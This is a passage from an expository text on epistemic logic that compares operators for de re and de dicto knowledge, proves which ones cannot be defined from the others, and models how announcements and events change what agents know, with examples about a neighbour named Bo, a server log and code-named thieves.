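At first Charlie cannot rule out any of the worlds. Bella knows that she is not a spy, which leaves u0 and u1. Erik is a spy, so he knows that the actual world is u0.

Then a message tells each person whether they are in danger. Bella learns that she is, which rules out u1. She can reason that she is not a spy, so one of her friends must be, and since it isn't Charlie, she now knows that it is Erik. Charlie learns that he is not in danger, which rules out u2 and u3. He can conclude that Bella is not a spy, but he learns nothing about Erik, who is not his friend.

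With d for "I am in danger", the two statements come apart in both directions:

| | KFd: "I know that all my friends are in danger" | FKd: "Each of my friends knows that they are in danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Erik, before the message | true | false |
| Erik, after the message | true | true |
| Charlie, before the message | false | false |
| Charlie, after the message | false | true |

Bella is the only friend either man has in the network. Erik knows from the start that she is in danger, because he is the one endangering her. Bella learns that she is in danger only when the message arrives. Even then Charlie doesn't know it, because for all he knows there are no spies.

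To express what a friend knows about me, Seligman and colleagues use an operator ↓n, which makes n a name for whoever is speaking. The formula ↓n ⟨F⟩K@_n d means "I have a friend who knows that I am in danger", while ⟨F⟩Kd means "I have a friend who knows that he himself is in danger".

### My neighbour's neighbour

Words like "boss" and "neighbour" refer to different people depending on who uses them. Naumov and Zhang call such words agentically non-rigid and allow them to be combined. In their example, Chris and Doug are buddies who both work for Alice, and Alice's buddy is Brittany. Chris can then refer to Alice as "my buddy's boss" and to Brittany as "my boss's buddy".

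A chain can go with "knows" in three ways. If Ann uses "my neighbour" for Bo, and the property is being noisy, the three readings are:

- My neighbour knows that she herself is noisy.
- I know that my neighbour is noisy.
- My neighbour knows that I am noisy.

Each expression must refer to exactly one person for each user, so suppose that Ann and Bo are each other's only neighbours. When Ann uses "my neighbour's neighbour", it refers to Ann. If we replace "my neighbour" with this expression, all three readings become "I know that I am noisy."

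Naumov and Zhang prove that the reading on which someone knows something about me is the most expressive. Together with @, which here shifts from a person to their boss or neighbour, it can define the other two readings, but they cannot define it. This is because there may be no way back to me after shifting to someone else. We can move from Chris to his boss, Alice, but her boss and buddy are not Chris, and her other expressions may not lead to him either. This problem doesn't arise with neighbours if each person has only one. "My neighbour knows that I am noisy" is true exactly when my neighbour knows that her neighbour is noisy, because I am her neighbour.

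In this logic, however, "my neighbour" refers to Bo in every world if Ann uses it, so it cannot represent case A, where Ann doesn't know who lives next door. Friendship logic can, because a person's friends may differ from world to world. The following formula is then true of Ann:

↓n K⟨F⟩⟨F⟩n

To know that you yourself are a neighbour is to know "I have a neighbour who has me as a neighbour." Ann has heard only footsteps and a radio, and there is nobody in particular whom she knows to be her neighbour. But those sounds are enough for her to know that she is a neighbour herself, because if someone is her neighbour, she is also theirs.

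## Can one kind of knowledge be defined in terms of the other?

Predicate logic expresses both de re and de dicto knowledge with K_a and ∃x, and distinguishes them by the order of the two. Egocentric logics, whose formulas are true or false of a person in a world, often have no variables, so they need another way to express the difference. Three of them give each kind of knowledge its own operator, which raises the question of whether one operator can be defined in terms of the other.

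An operator is definable from others if every formula that contains it is equivalent to a formula that contains only the others. Two formulas are equivalent if they are true of the same people in the same worlds in every model. We can show that an operator is definable by writing down a formula that defines it, but to show that it isn't, we have to rule out infinitely many candidate formulas.

### How to prove that something cannot be defined

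*Truth Set Algebra* (Knight, Naumov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this with an example from elementary logic. We can define "p or q" using only "if", as "if (if p then q) then q", but we cannot define "p and q" using only "if".

There are four ways to make p and q true or false. Call the set of those in which a formula is true its truth set. If we start with p and q and combine them using only "if", we get just six truth sets, those of

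- p
- q
- p or q
- if p then q
- if q then p
- a formula that is always true.

Each of the 36 ways to combine two of these six sets with "if" gives one of the six again. Each of the six has at least two members, but "p and q" is true in only one of the four ways of assigning truth values to p and q. So no formula built with "if" alone is equivalent to "p and q".

To prove that one kind of knowledge cannot be defined in terms of the other, we can choose a model, find a family of truth sets closed under the permitted operators, and show that the truth set of the formula we want to define is outside it. The more common method, bisimulation, compares two models that no formula of the smaller language can distinguish.

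### Knowing of Bo and knowing of whoever is named Bo

In Naumov and Ovchinnikova's logic, each name belongs to exactly one person in each world, but may belong to different people in different worlds. The logic has three operators:

- @_n φ is true of d at w if φ is true at w of the person named n there.
- R_n φ is true of d at w if, in every world that d cannot tell apart from w, φ is true of the person who has the name n in w.
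- D_n φ is true of d at w if, in every world that d cannot tell apart from w, φ is true of whoever has the name n in that world.

Let p mean "lives next door to Ann". In case B, where Ann has seen Bo but doesn't know her name, R_Bo p is true of Ann and D_Bo p is false. In case C, where Ann has only read Bo's name on the letterbox, R_Bo p is false of Ann and D_Bo p is true. In Wang and Seligman's notation, R_Bo p corresponds to [x := Bo] K_a N(a,x) and D_Bo p to K_a N(a,Bo).

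The reporter supplies the name in R_Bo p. In case B, R_Bo p is true of Ann in the actual world, but she doesn't know that it is. One of her alternatives is w3, where d2 has the name Bo, and R_Bo p is false there because she knows that d2 lives elsewhere.

D_n is definable from R_n and @_n, because D_n φ is equivalent to R_m @_n φ for any names m and n. For example, D_Bo p is equivalent to R_Cy @_Bo p, which means that Ann knows of Cy that Bo lives next door to her. To evaluate this formula, we follow Cy into each of Ann's alternatives, but because of @_Bo we then evaluate p at whoever is named Bo there, so it makes no difference who Cy is. Similarly, Lewis treated the belief that a glue dissolves in acetone as ascribing to yourself the property of living in a world where it does.

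Neither R_n nor @_n is enough alone. @_n cannot express what anyone knows, because it never leads to another world. To show that R_n is not enough, Naumov and Ovchinnikova use a model with four worlds and two agents, for which we can take the worlds from Ann's table and the agents d1 and d2. Suppose that neither agent can tell w1 from w4, or w2 from w3. This would be the case if both had read only the label on the letterbox, which settles whether Bo lives next door but not which person Bo is.

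| World | Person named Bo | Person next door (p) | R_Bo p is true of | D_Bo p is true of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | d1 | d1 | nobody | both |
| w4 | d2 | d2 | nobody | both |
| w2 | d1 | d2 | nobody | nobody |
| w3 | d2 | d1 | nobody | nobody |

The agents are unsure even of their own names and addresses, which is bizarre, but a definition has to work in every model.

Each person lives next door in one world of each pair and not in the other. So nobody knows of anybody that they live next door, or that they don't, and R_Bo p and R_Bo ¬p are false everywhere. Formulas built from p with "not", "or" and R_Bo therefore have only four possible truth sets: those of p, ¬p, an always-true formula and an always-false one. D_Bo p has none of these truth sets, because it is true of both people in w1 and w4 and of nobody in w2 and w3. The proof needs the second pair of worlds because without it D_Bo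 p would be true everywhere, and its truth set would be one of the four.

In the other direction, R_n is not definable even from D_n and @_n together. Two worlds, w1 and w4, are enough to show this. Suppose that Ann is in case C and cannot tell them apart, but the landlord has met the tenant and can. In both worlds, the person named Bo lives next door. So @_Bo p and D_Bo p are true of everybody in both worlds, and @_Bo ¬p and D_Bo ¬p are true of nobody. Again we get only the same four kinds of truth set, and each of them includes both Ann and the landlord or neither. But R_Bo p is true of the landlord and false of Ann. (Naumov and Ovchinnikova's own model contains only d1 and d2, with d1 in Ann's position and d2 in the landlord's.)

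These results are as strong as they could be. R_m @_n φ is a single recipe that works for every formula φ. The proofs show that no formula in the smaller language is equivalent to R_Bo p, which rules out even the weaker possibility that each formula with R_n is equivalent to some formula without it but no general recipe exists for finding that formula.

The definition of D_n fails, however, if the same name can refer to different people depending on who uses it. Let "bf" stand for "best friend". If Ann knows of Cy that his best friend is noisy, it doesn't follow that she knows that her own best friend is noisy. Once the language includes names like this, D_n can't be defined using only R_n and @_n. Adding a name "se", which refers to whoever uses it, solves the problem. The original definition worked whichever person R_n picked out, but that person now has to be Ann herself. D_bf φ is equivalent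 to R_se @_bf φ, which means that Ann knows of herself that her best friend is φ.

### Knowing who did it

Cases B and C also differ in what Ann would say if asked who lives next door. *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (Epstein and Naumov 2021) introduces this subject with a murder case. In July 1981 an estate agent found two bodies in a house near Santa Barbara, California. Within days Russ Birchim, a spokesman for the sheriff's office, said that officers knew who had committed the murders. It was the man who had attacked another couple in the neighbourhood with a knife 22 months earlier, whom deputies called the Night Stalker.

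The police took almost 40 years to find out that the Night Stalker was also the man they called the East Area Rapist, and that he was DeAngelo, a former police sergeant. Did Birchim know in 1981 who the murderer was?

Epstein and Naumov answered that whether someone knows who a person is depends on the set of names in use, which they call a name space. Birchim knew who the murderer was under a name space that contained "Night Stalker" but not under one that contained "East Area Rapist". They used a single operator for "knows who" and treated the name space as fixed. Their name spaces resemble Aloni's conceptual covers but are less strict, because one person may have several names and several people may share a name.

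Epstein and Naumov also argued that de re and de dicto knowledge differ only in their name spaces. Corsi and Orlandelli had contrasted knowing who Obama is in a school exam with knowing it at a White House party. Epstein and Naumov held that the exam identifies people by job title and the party identifies them by appearance, and that neither way of identifying Obama is closer to the man himself.

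Two years later, Epstein, Naumov and Tao, in *An Egocentric Logic of De Dicto and De Re Knowing Who*, gave the two kinds of knowledge separate operators. Here we can write them as Who_D and Who_R:

- Who_D φ is true of d at w if there is a name such that, in all of d's alternatives, φ is true of everybody d refers to by that name.
- Who_R φ is true of d at w if there is a person who is present in all of d's alternatives and of whom φ is true in each.

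Every name must refer to at least one person who is present. Otherwise, anyone who used the name "Santa Claus" would know who the murderer was, because φ is vacuously true of everyone with a name that nobody present has.

Who_R φ is ∃x K_a φ(x). Birchim could not tell a world where DeAngelo was the murderer from one where somebody else was, but "Night Stalker" referred to the murderer in both worlds. So Who_D "is the murderer" was true of Birchim, but Who_R "is the murderer" was not. Ann is in the same position in case C if the only names are proper names.

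The operators can also apply to each other. In the party game Mafia, suppose one of three players is secretly the mafia and has chosen a victim from the other two, but the host hasn't yet announced who it is. A player who is not the mafia doesn't know who the victim is in either sense. But that player knows de dicto who knows de re who the victim is, namely the mafia, so Who_D Who_R "is the victim" is true of that player.

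### Four operators that cannot replace one another

The language also contains K, for "I know that I am", and A, for "everybody present is". Epstein and colleagues prove that none of the four operators can be defined in terms of the other three.

The argument about Who_R uses two versions of a small model with two worlds, which we can tell as a story about Ann, Bo and Cy. In one world Bo lives next door to Ann, and in the other Cy does. Ann can tell the worlds apart in the first version but not in the second, while what Bo and Cy can tell apart is the same in both. The only name is "self", so Who_D means the same as K.

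In the second version, exchanging Bo and Cy turns one world into the other, so any formula without Who_R that is true of Ann in one world is true of her in the other. Whether Ann can tell the worlds apart therefore makes no difference to such formulas, and they have the same truth values in both versions. But Ann knows who her neighbour is only in the first version, so Who_R p is true of her in the first and false in the second.

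This proof relies on the shortage of names. If the language had a name that belonged to Bo in both worlds, then in the world where Bo is next door, Who_D p would be true of Ann in the first version but not in the second.

The proof for Who_D is simpler. It uses two models with the same single world, where p is true of one person and false of another. The only name belongs to the first person in one model and to the second person in the other. K, A and Who_R do not depend on names, so formulas built from them have the same truth value in both models, but the truth value of Who_D p differs.

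Another model, which deals with both K and A, has two worlds and two people, neither of whom can tell the worlds apart. The first person has property p in both worlds, and the second has it in only one. The only name belongs to the first person.

- In the world where both have p, only the first person knows "I am p". Formulas with A, Who_D and Who_R cannot express this difference, because in this model all three give the same answer for both people.
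- A p is true in that world and false in the other. Formulas with K, Who_D and Who_R cannot express this about the first person, because they concern only what that person is like and what that person knows, which are the same in both worlds.

The operators also obey different laws. If Ann knows that she herself is noisy, then there is someone whom she knows to be noisy, namely Ann. So K φ implies Who_R φ. But K φ doesn't imply Who_D φ, because Ann may have no name for herself. Epstein and colleagues give complete axioms for K, A and Who_D. Three of these concern knowing who:

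- If nobody is φ, Ann doesn't know who is φ.
- If Ann knows that everybody who is φ is also ψ, and knows who is φ, then she knows who is ψ.
- If Ann knows who is φ, she knows that she knows who is φ.

All three are also true of Who_R, but axioms for Who_R would have to include at least the principle about K. The paper leaves open the problem of finding these axioms, which is expected to need new techniques.

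### Ann at the museum

Naumov and Pavlova define operators for being aware of another agent, which we can write as Aware_R and Aware_D. In their museum example, a woman also called Ann sees an unmarked police car and knows that her taxi has arrived, but doesn't know where it is.

The model has two worlds. In the actual world, w1, the car in front of Ann is a police car and the taxi is round the corner. In w2, the car in front of her is the taxi, and there is no car round the corner. Ann cannot tell the worlds apart.

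The two operators have the following truth conditions:

- Aware_R φ is true of d at w if somebody is φ at w and is present in all of d's alternatives.
- Aware_D φ is true of d at w if, in every one of d's alternatives, somebody is φ.

("Somebody" includes cars, which count as agents here.)

Aware_D φ is therefore the same as K_a ∃x φ(x), the weakest kind of de dicto knowledge, which Ann has about her neighbour even in case A. Aware_R φ says that there is an x that is φ, and that Ann knows that x exists:

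∃x (φ(x) ∧ K_a (x exists))

Aware_R requires x to be φ only in the actual world. In the museum example, Aware_R "is a police car" is true of Ann because the car in front of her is present in both worlds and is a police car in the actual one, but ∃x K_a "x is a police car" is false because the same car is a taxi in w2.

So Aware_R φ is weaker than ∃x K_a φ(x), which implies it because anyone who is φ in all of Ann's alternatives is present in all of them and is φ in the actual world. Aware_R φ doesn't even imply Aware_D φ. There is no police car in w2, so Ann is not de dicto aware of one. Nor does Aware_D φ imply Aware_R φ. There is a taxi in each world, but the only one in w1 is missing from w2, so Ann is aware of a taxi de dicto but not de re.

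Besides the usual axioms for K, there are five groups of axioms:

- *Self-awareness.* φ implies Aware_R φ, and K φ implies Aware_D φ. This is because Ann is present in all her alternatives. If she is noisy, there is somebody noisy of whom she is aware, even if she doesn't realise that she is noisy.
- *Introspection.* Aware_D φ implies K Aware_D φ. The same is not true of Aware_R. Ann is de re aware of a police car in w1 but not in w2, so she doesn't know that she is.
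- *Falsehood.* Nobody can be aware, in either sense, of someone with an impossible property.
- *Disjunctivity.* If Ann is de re aware of someone who is φ or ψ, she is de re aware of someone who is φ or de re aware of someone who is ψ.
- *General awareness.* If Ann is de dicto aware of someone who is aware of a taxi, in either sense, then she is de dicto aware of a taxi.

Disjunctivity holds for de re awareness but not for de re knowledge. Having seen Bo in a white uniform, Ann may know of her that she is a nurse or a dentist, without knowing of anybody that they are a nurse or of anybody that they are a dentist. But Ann is aware of a nurse or aware of a dentist, because Bo is in fact one or the other and awareness doesn't require Ann to know which.

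The axioms also imply that if Ann knows that she is de re aware of a taxi, she is de dicto aware of one. By self-awareness, she is de dicto aware of somebody who is de re aware of a taxi, namely herself. By general awareness, she is then de dicto aware of a taxi. In the museum, she is de dicto aware of a taxi but does not know that she is de re aware of one.

Naumov and Pavlova prove that their axioms are complete. The difficult part is constructing a world with no taxi for an agent who is not de dicto aware of one. Nobody in that world can be aware of a taxi, or of anybody who is aware of a taxi, and so on. In their example, a world can be free of spies only if Ann is unaware of any spy, of anyone who is aware of a spy, and of anyone who is aware of such a person, however long the chain.

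The paper doesn't prove that its operators are undefinable in terms of each other. The museum example shows only that neither operator implies the other, and a stronger operator can still be definable from a weaker one.

The table lists the six operators alongside formulas with quantifiers and gives their truth values when φ is "is Ann's neighbour". The only name is "Bo", and the same people are present in every world.

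| Operator | Formula with quantifiers | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_Bo φ | ∃x (x = Bo ∧ K_a φ(x)) | false | true | false |
| D_Bo φ | K_a φ(Bo) | false | false | true |
| Who_R φ | ∃x K_a φ(x) | false | true | false |
| Who_D φ | K_a φ(n), for some name n | false | false | true |
| Aware_R φ | ∃x (φ(x) ∧ K_a (x exists)) | true | true | true |
| Aware_D φ | K_a ∃x φ(x) | true | true | true |

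Aware_R φ is true even in case A, where Ann has heard only footsteps. When everybody exists in every world, she counts as aware of everybody, so the formula requires only that she have a neighbour. The operator is useful only when Ann may be unsure who exists. If we changed the model so that Bo was missing from some of her alternatives in case A, Aware_R φ would be false.

### Undefinability and the philosophers' question

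Kaplan tried to reduce de re belief to de dicto belief and a relation between a person and a name. Burge argued that no such reduction was possible. The theorem that R_n cannot be defined from D_n and @_n may seem to prove Burge right.

The theorem does rule out reducing de re knowledge of Bo to knowledge about whoever is named Bo. In the model with Ann and the landlord, exactly the same formulas with D_Bo and @_Bo are true of both of them, so a complete list of what each knows about whoever is named Bo would be the same for both. Yet the landlord knows of Bo that she is a neighbour, and Ann doesn't.

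Kaplan's account differs from that reduction because it also requires the name to be vivid and its bearer to have played a part in how the knower came by it. The language can express neither condition. A definition becomes possible if we let the language quantify over names and express which ones Ann can track, meaning that they belong to the same person in all her alternatives. R_Bo φ is then true of Ann if some name that she can track belongs to Bo and D_n φ is true for that name n. The converse also holds if there is such a name for everyone. In case B, it might be "the woman with that face". Burge and his opponents disagree about whether Ann's thoughts always contain such a name, and a model cannot settle this because we decide which names to include.

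The theorem does not refute latitudinarians either, who hold that any description is enough for de re knowledge. On Sosa's definition, Ann already knows of Bo in case C that she is a neighbour, because Ann knows that whoever is named Bo is one, and Bo has that name. A latitudinarian would therefore say that de re knowledge is easy to define and that R_n is a different notion. The clause for R_n requires the same person to be φ in all of Ann's alternatives, and a latitudinarian can accept the whole proof while denying that "knows of" requires this.

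Defining one kind of knowledge in terms of the other doesn't show that the first reduces to the second. D_Bo p is equivalent to R_Cy @_Bo p, but we wouldn't conclude that Ann's knowledge that Bo lives next door is knowledge about Cy. The equivalence holds because, in this logic, any fact about a world counts as a property of everyone in it.

All these results also depend on the language. Wang and Seligman express both kinds of knowledge with one knowledge operator and an assignment, while predicate logic uses a single K_a and a quantifier. Neither language has a separate de re operator that would need defining. But both allow K_a to apply to a formula containing a variable whose value is set outside the operator. Quine doubted that this made sense, so a philosopher who shares his doubts will not regard expressing de re knowledge this way as a reduction.

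The truth conditions for R_n and D_n depend on the same three things: what Ann cannot rule out, who has which name, and who is the same person from one world to the next. Anyone who accepts all three can account for both kinds of knowledge, whether or not one operator can be defined in terms of the other. The third is the controversial one, and Naumov and Pavlova say explicitly that they assume it.

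## How does new information turn one kind of knowledge into the other?

In each of Ann's cases so far, what she knows has stayed the same. Now suppose the landlord correctly says, "Bo is Ann's neighbour," and everybody there hears it and can see that the others have heard it too. Logicians call this a public announcement and model it by deleting every world in which the announced sentence is false, leaving the links between the remaining worlds unchanged.

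In the four-world model, the person named Bo lives next door in w1 and w4 but not in w2 and w3, so the landlord's remark rules out w2 and w3. What Ann learns depends on which worlds she had not already ruled out.

| What Ann had to go on | Alternatives before | Alternatives after |
|---|---|---|
| Footsteps (case A) | w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1, w4 |
| Seeing the woman with the key (case B) | w1, w3 | w1 |
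| The name on the letterbox (case C) | w1, w4 | w1, w4 |
| Knowing Bo from work | w1, w2 | w1 |

If Ann starts in case A, she ends up in case C. She has a name for her neighbour, but there is still nobody whom she knows to be her neighbour. In case B, she learns the name of the woman she saw. If she knows Bo from work, she learns that her colleague lives next door, so she gains de re knowledge from a remark that mentions only a name. In case C, she learns nothing, because she already knew the name from the letterbox.

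Charles and Dave in Wang and Seligman's murder example differ in the same way. Charles saw the killing, so if he heard that Bob killed Adam, he would learn the names of the men he saw (if there was only one killing). Dave would learn nothing more from hearing it.

### When does a name lead to a person?

Dynamic epistemic logic lets us state exactly what Ann must know beforehand for the landlord's remark to give her de re knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) describes the field as the study of modal logics of model change. These logics have operators for events. For example, [!φ]ψ means that if φ is true, ψ will be true after a public announcement of φ.

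We can often eliminate such operators with what logicians call reduction axioms, which rewrite a statement about the situation after an event as a statement about the situation before it. Liberman and colleagues give reduction axioms for a language with quantifiers. Two facts are enough here. An announcement does not change where anybody lives, and Ann knows something after an announcement if she knew beforehand that it would be true once the announcement had been made. So if Bo is Ann's neighbour, "after the landlord's remark, there is someone whom Ann knows to be her neighbour" is equivalent to

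∃x K_a (N(a,Bo) → N(a,x))

There must be someone of whom Ann already knows that if Bo is her neighbour, then this person is.

The formula is true if Ann knows who Bo is, or if she already knows of someone that they are her neighbour, but it can also be true when she knows neither. Suppose d2 tells her, "I'm not your neighbour Bo," and Ann can't tell whether d2 has another name, lives elsewhere, or both. This rules out only w4. No single person is next door in all three remaining worlds, and no single person is named Bo in all three. The landlord's remark then rules out w2 and w3, so Ann knows who her neighbour is and who Bo is.

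Deleting worlds cannot take away Ann's knowledge that a particular person is her neighbour, because if d1 is next door in all of Ann's alternatives, d1 is also next door in any that remain. For Ann to go from de re knowledge back to de dicto knowledge, something in the building has to change without her being sure of it, and a public announcement cannot represent such a change.

### Events that people cannot tell apart

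Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig represent such changes in dynamic term-modal logic, which adds events to a logic whose knowers may be names or variables. An action model is a set of events, each of which is something that might be happening. It specifies three things:

- Each event has a *precondition*, a sentence that must be true in a world for the event to happen there.
- Each event has *postconditions*, which determine the facts afterwards. For a simple statement such as N(a,Bo), the postcondition is a formula, and the statement is true after the event if that formula was true before it. By default the formula is the statement itself, so nothing changes.
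- Each pair of events has an *edge-condition*, a formula with one free variable, x*. Anyone of whom it is true cannot tell the first event from the second.

An operation called the product update applies an action model to a model of what people know:

1. Pair each world with every event whose precondition is true there. The pairs are the new worlds.
2. Link (w,e) to (v,f) for a person if that person could not tell w from v and the edge-condition from e to f is true of them at w.
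3. Use the postconditions to set the facts in each new world. Everybody keeps their name.

A public announcement is the special case with a single event, whose precondition is the announced sentence.

Suppose Ann has ruled out everything except w1, so she knows that Bo is her neighbour and who Bo is. She also knows that Bo and the other candidate have been talking about swapping flats. One night she hears a removal van. In one possible event the two swap flats, and in the other the van is for somebody else and nothing changes. Neither event has a precondition. The edge-condition between them is "x* is Ann", since the other two know whether they have moved.

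The product update gives two worlds that Ann cannot tell apart, one with d1 next door and one with d2. She still knows that someone is her neighbour, but she no longer knows of anyone that they are her neighbour. She also still knows who Bo is, because Bo has the same name in both worlds.

A product update never adds people to the domain or removes them, and *On the Role of Postconditions in Dynamic First-Order Epistemic Logic* (2022) makes the same assumption. So if the van brings Ann a different neighbour, that neighbour must already have been in the model.

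In ordinary dynamic epistemic logic, an action model lists, for each agent, the events that agent cannot tell apart. Kooi pointed out that this doesn't work when the agents belong to the model and not to the language, because a formula about the action would have to contain d1 herself instead of a name for her. He instead sorted agents into groups by formulas that are true of them, and Liberman and colleagues show that edge-conditions achieve the same thing. In one of their examples, a speaker announces the colour of a box, and the announcement carries only to the next room. The edge-condition is that x* is neither in the speaker's room nor in an adjacent one, and it applies however many agents there are.

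Step 2 evaluates the conditions at the starting world. If a condition is true of Bo in one world and false in another, she may therefore be unable to tell the first world from the second but able to tell the second from the first. That makes no sense for this kind of knowledge, so the conditions need to be chosen carefully.

### The boss and the log file

Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig's main example takes place in a company with a top boss, a manager who reports to her, and a junior who reports to the manager. The server has broken down after the manager and the junior both tampered with it. It could have failed by itself, or either of them could have made a mistake. The junior made the mistake, but nobody knows that.

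The boss sends for the log file. It may say that nobody made a mistake, that the manager did, that the junior did, or only that somebody did. These are the four events. The edge-condition between any two of them is "x* has a boss", so only the top boss can tell what the log says. Three worlds and four events make twelve pairs, and five of them satisfy the preconditions:

| World | Who made a mistake | What the log says |
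|---|---|---|
| s1 | nobody | nobody did |
| s2 | the manager | the manager did |
| s3 | the manager | somebody did |
| s4 (actual) | the junior | the junior did |
| s5 | the junior | somebody did |

The boss knows that the junior made the mistake. The employees cannot rule out any of the five worlds, so they don't know whether anybody made a mistake, or how much the boss knows.

She then makes two announcements. With b for the boss and M(x) for "x made a mistake", they are:

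- "I know that somebody made a mistake": K_b ∃x M(x). This is false only in s1, so s1 goes. The employees now know de dicto that somebody made a mistake. They don't know whether the boss knows who it was, because in s3 and s5 she does not.
- "I know who made a mistake": ∃x K_b M(x). This deletes s3 and s5. The employees now know that there is someone whom the boss knows to have made a mistake.

Only s2 and s4 are left, and the employees still don't know of anyone that they made a mistake. Being told that another person has de re knowledge gives them de dicto knowledge of what that person knows. If m is the manager, K_m ∃x K_b M(x) is true but ∃x K_m K_b M(x) is false.

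The boss then fires the manager and promotes the junior to report directly to her. Three postconditions remove the links between the boss and the manager and between the manager and the junior, and add one between the boss and the junior. Everybody knows the new hierarchy, but neither employee knows who made the mistake. They might guess that it was the manager, which would be wrong, since the boss believes that only a bad superior lets employees make mistakes. The model contains no such reasoning, because the event has no precondition that mentions the mistake, so both s2 and s4 remain in the model.

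### Messages in code names

In Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig's other example, two thieves hold two hostages in a building while a police officer waits outside. The thieves call each other Tokyo and Berlin, and they call one especially valuable hostage The Asset. Everyone inside knows who has which code name. The officer knows who all four people are and which two are thieves, but not who has which code name.

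| World | Tokyo | Berlin | The Asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (actual) | first thief | second thief | first hostage |
| k2 | second thief | first thief | first hostage |
| k3 | first thief | second thief | second hostage |
| k4 | second thief | first thief | second hostage |

The thieves persuade The Asset to join them in return for a share of the loot, and everyone, including the officer, notices that The Asset has joined. The postcondition links The Asset to everybody already in the thieves' network. The first hostage joins in k1 and k2, and the second in k3 and k4. The people inside know which hostage has joined, but the officer knows only that one of them has.

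If the thieves now broadcast that Tokyo and The Asset are working together, the officer hears the message but learns nothing, because it is true in all four worlds. Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig regard this as a kind of privacy that private announcements do not capture, because outsiders receive the message without knowing whom it is about, whereas they would miss a private announcement.

Another public announcement changes this by identifying The Asset as the first hostage, using his ordinary name. It deletes k3 and k4, so the officer now knows of the first hostage that he has joined. This works because she already knew who had that name. She still can't tell which thief is Tokyo, since k1 and k2 remain, but the network is the same in both worlds, so she knows who is working with whom.

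Instructions that change facts by name can conflict when somebody has two names. In k1, the instruction about The Asset links the first hostage to Tokyo, but by default nothing changes for his ordinary name, so under that name he stays unlinked. In the 2019 definition as written, the instruction for any pair of names can remove a link, so the default would cancel the new one. We can repair the example with one instruction for all names, so that two people are linked afterwards if they were linked before, or if one of them is The Asset and the other was already in the network.

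In the same paper, Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig also answer an open question about KDL ("knowledge, diffusion and learning"), an earlier logic in which people learn facts about their neighbours in a social network. By translating KDL into dynamic term-modal logic, they obtain a complete and decidable system for it when the number of agents is finite. KDL's learning rule compares each neighbour, as an individual, from one world to the next, so Ann may learn of Bo that her arm is in plaster without learning that Bo is a neighbour.

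### Announcing who somebody is

The boss in the server example announces *that* she knows who made the mistake. Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig call this a de re announcement because it is about de re knowledge. Cohen, Tang and Wang's *De Re Updates* is about events that give listeners de re knowledge, such as announcing *who* made the mistake.

Their method is to put an assignment in front of an ordinary announcement:

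- [x := Bo][!N(a,x)] announces of Bo that she is Ann's neighbour. The landlord might point to her and say, "She is your neighbour."
- [x := Bo][!x = Bo] announces who Bo is. The landlord might point to her and say, "This is Bo."

Since Bo is d1 in the actual world, each announcement deletes the worlds in which the sentence is false of d1. "She is your neighbour" deletes w2 and w4, and "This is Bo" deletes w3 and w4. The table shows which worlds Ann has left after each of the landlord's three remarks.

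| Before | "Bo is your neighbour" | "She is your neighbour" | "This is Bo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | w1, w4 | w1, w3 | w1, w2 |
| Case B | w1 | w1, w3 | w1 |
| Case C | w1, w4 | w1 | w1 |
| Knows Bo from work | w1 | w1 | w1, w2 |

In case A, the first remark puts Ann in case C and the second puts her in case B. She learns everything from any two of the three remarks.

Kooi gives an everyday example of people who need the third kind of remark. Teachers may know the list of their new students' names by heart and still not know which name belongs to which student, and reading the list out again won't help them.

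*De Re Updates* uses a model just like case C to show that in some situations no sentence would help. Exchanging d1 and d2 turns w1 into w4 and w4 into w1. So every sentence built only from "Bo", "Ann" and "neighbour" is either true in both worlds or false in both, and announcing it cannot tell Ann which world she is in. She can know every such truth and still not know of anyone that they are her neighbour. The paper suggests a connection with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour, and who seems to learn something when she first sees red.

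The comparison is limited because Ann's difficulty comes from a small vocabulary. If she knows which woman works at the bakery, she learns as much from "Bo works at the bakery" as she would from someone pointing at Bo. The hostage's ordinary name was just as informative to the police officer. But philosophers disagree about whether any addition to Mary's vocabulary could have taught her what red looks like.

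### Why pointing seemed to break the rules

Logicians had found it hard to fit announcements like "This is Bo" into dynamic epistemic logic. Plaza introduced public announcements in a paper that also discussed knowing the value of something, such as a password. He left open how to axiomatise that kind of knowledge together with announcements, and Wang and Fan later showed that the usual reduction is impossible in his language. We also cannot replace "this is the password" with a choice among "the password is 1", "the password is 2" and so on, because there are infinitely many numbers.

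A 2017 proposal introduced a single operator that deletes every world in which the password differs from the actual one. But this operator violates a basic principle known as "no miracles". Under this principle, if Ann can come to know something through an event, she already knew that it would be true if the event took place. Suppose the landlord points to d1 and says, "This is Bo." Ann then knows that d1 is Bo. She did not know beforehand that his saying "This is Bo" would have this result, because for all she knew he would point to d2.

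Once x stands for d1, "x is Bo" is an ordinary announcement, and Ann knew beforehand that if it were true, d1 would be Bo. She didn't know whom the landlord would pick. The principle therefore holds for the announcement, and only combining it with the assignment of x seems to violate the principle.

The reduction axioms also hold here, with one added for moving an announcement past an assignment. The assignment might change the value of a variable that the announcement uses, so this axiom first stores the old value in a new variable. Announcements therefore add nothing to what the language can express. But the language without them is already undecidable for knowledge, so the reduction does not provide a mechanical test of validity.

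The combination also gives a new description of what Ann knows in case C. With n for "Ann's neighbour", the following is true there and false in case A:

K_a [x := Bo][!x = Bo][y := n] K_a (y = n)

Ann knows that if someone showed her who Bo is, she would know who her neighbour is. She knows how the answer to "Who is my neighbour?" depends on the answer to "Who is Bo?", and she needs only an introduction to Bo to turn this into de re knowledge.

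Listeners may also hear the same thing and learn different amounts. In one of the paper's examples, two people hear that 12 is a password. The first knows it is Cindy's, but the second can't tell whether it is Cindy's or Dave's. Modelling this takes two events, "x is Cindy's password" and "x is Dave's password", which only the second listener can't tell apart. Afterwards the first listener knows Cindy's password. The second knows neither password, but knows of 12 that it belongs to Cindy or Dave, and that the first listener knows whose it is.

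According to the paper, its framework probably can't represent telling somebody a numerical password in private. An outsider who knows that this has happened but hasn't heard the number can't rule out any number, so the model would need a separate event for each one, and a finite model has too few.

### A note that nobody signed

Sometimes people learn a fact but not who told them. Suppose Ann finds an unsigned note on the landing saying that the landlord is selling the building. Bo and Cy already knew, and both know that Ann did not.

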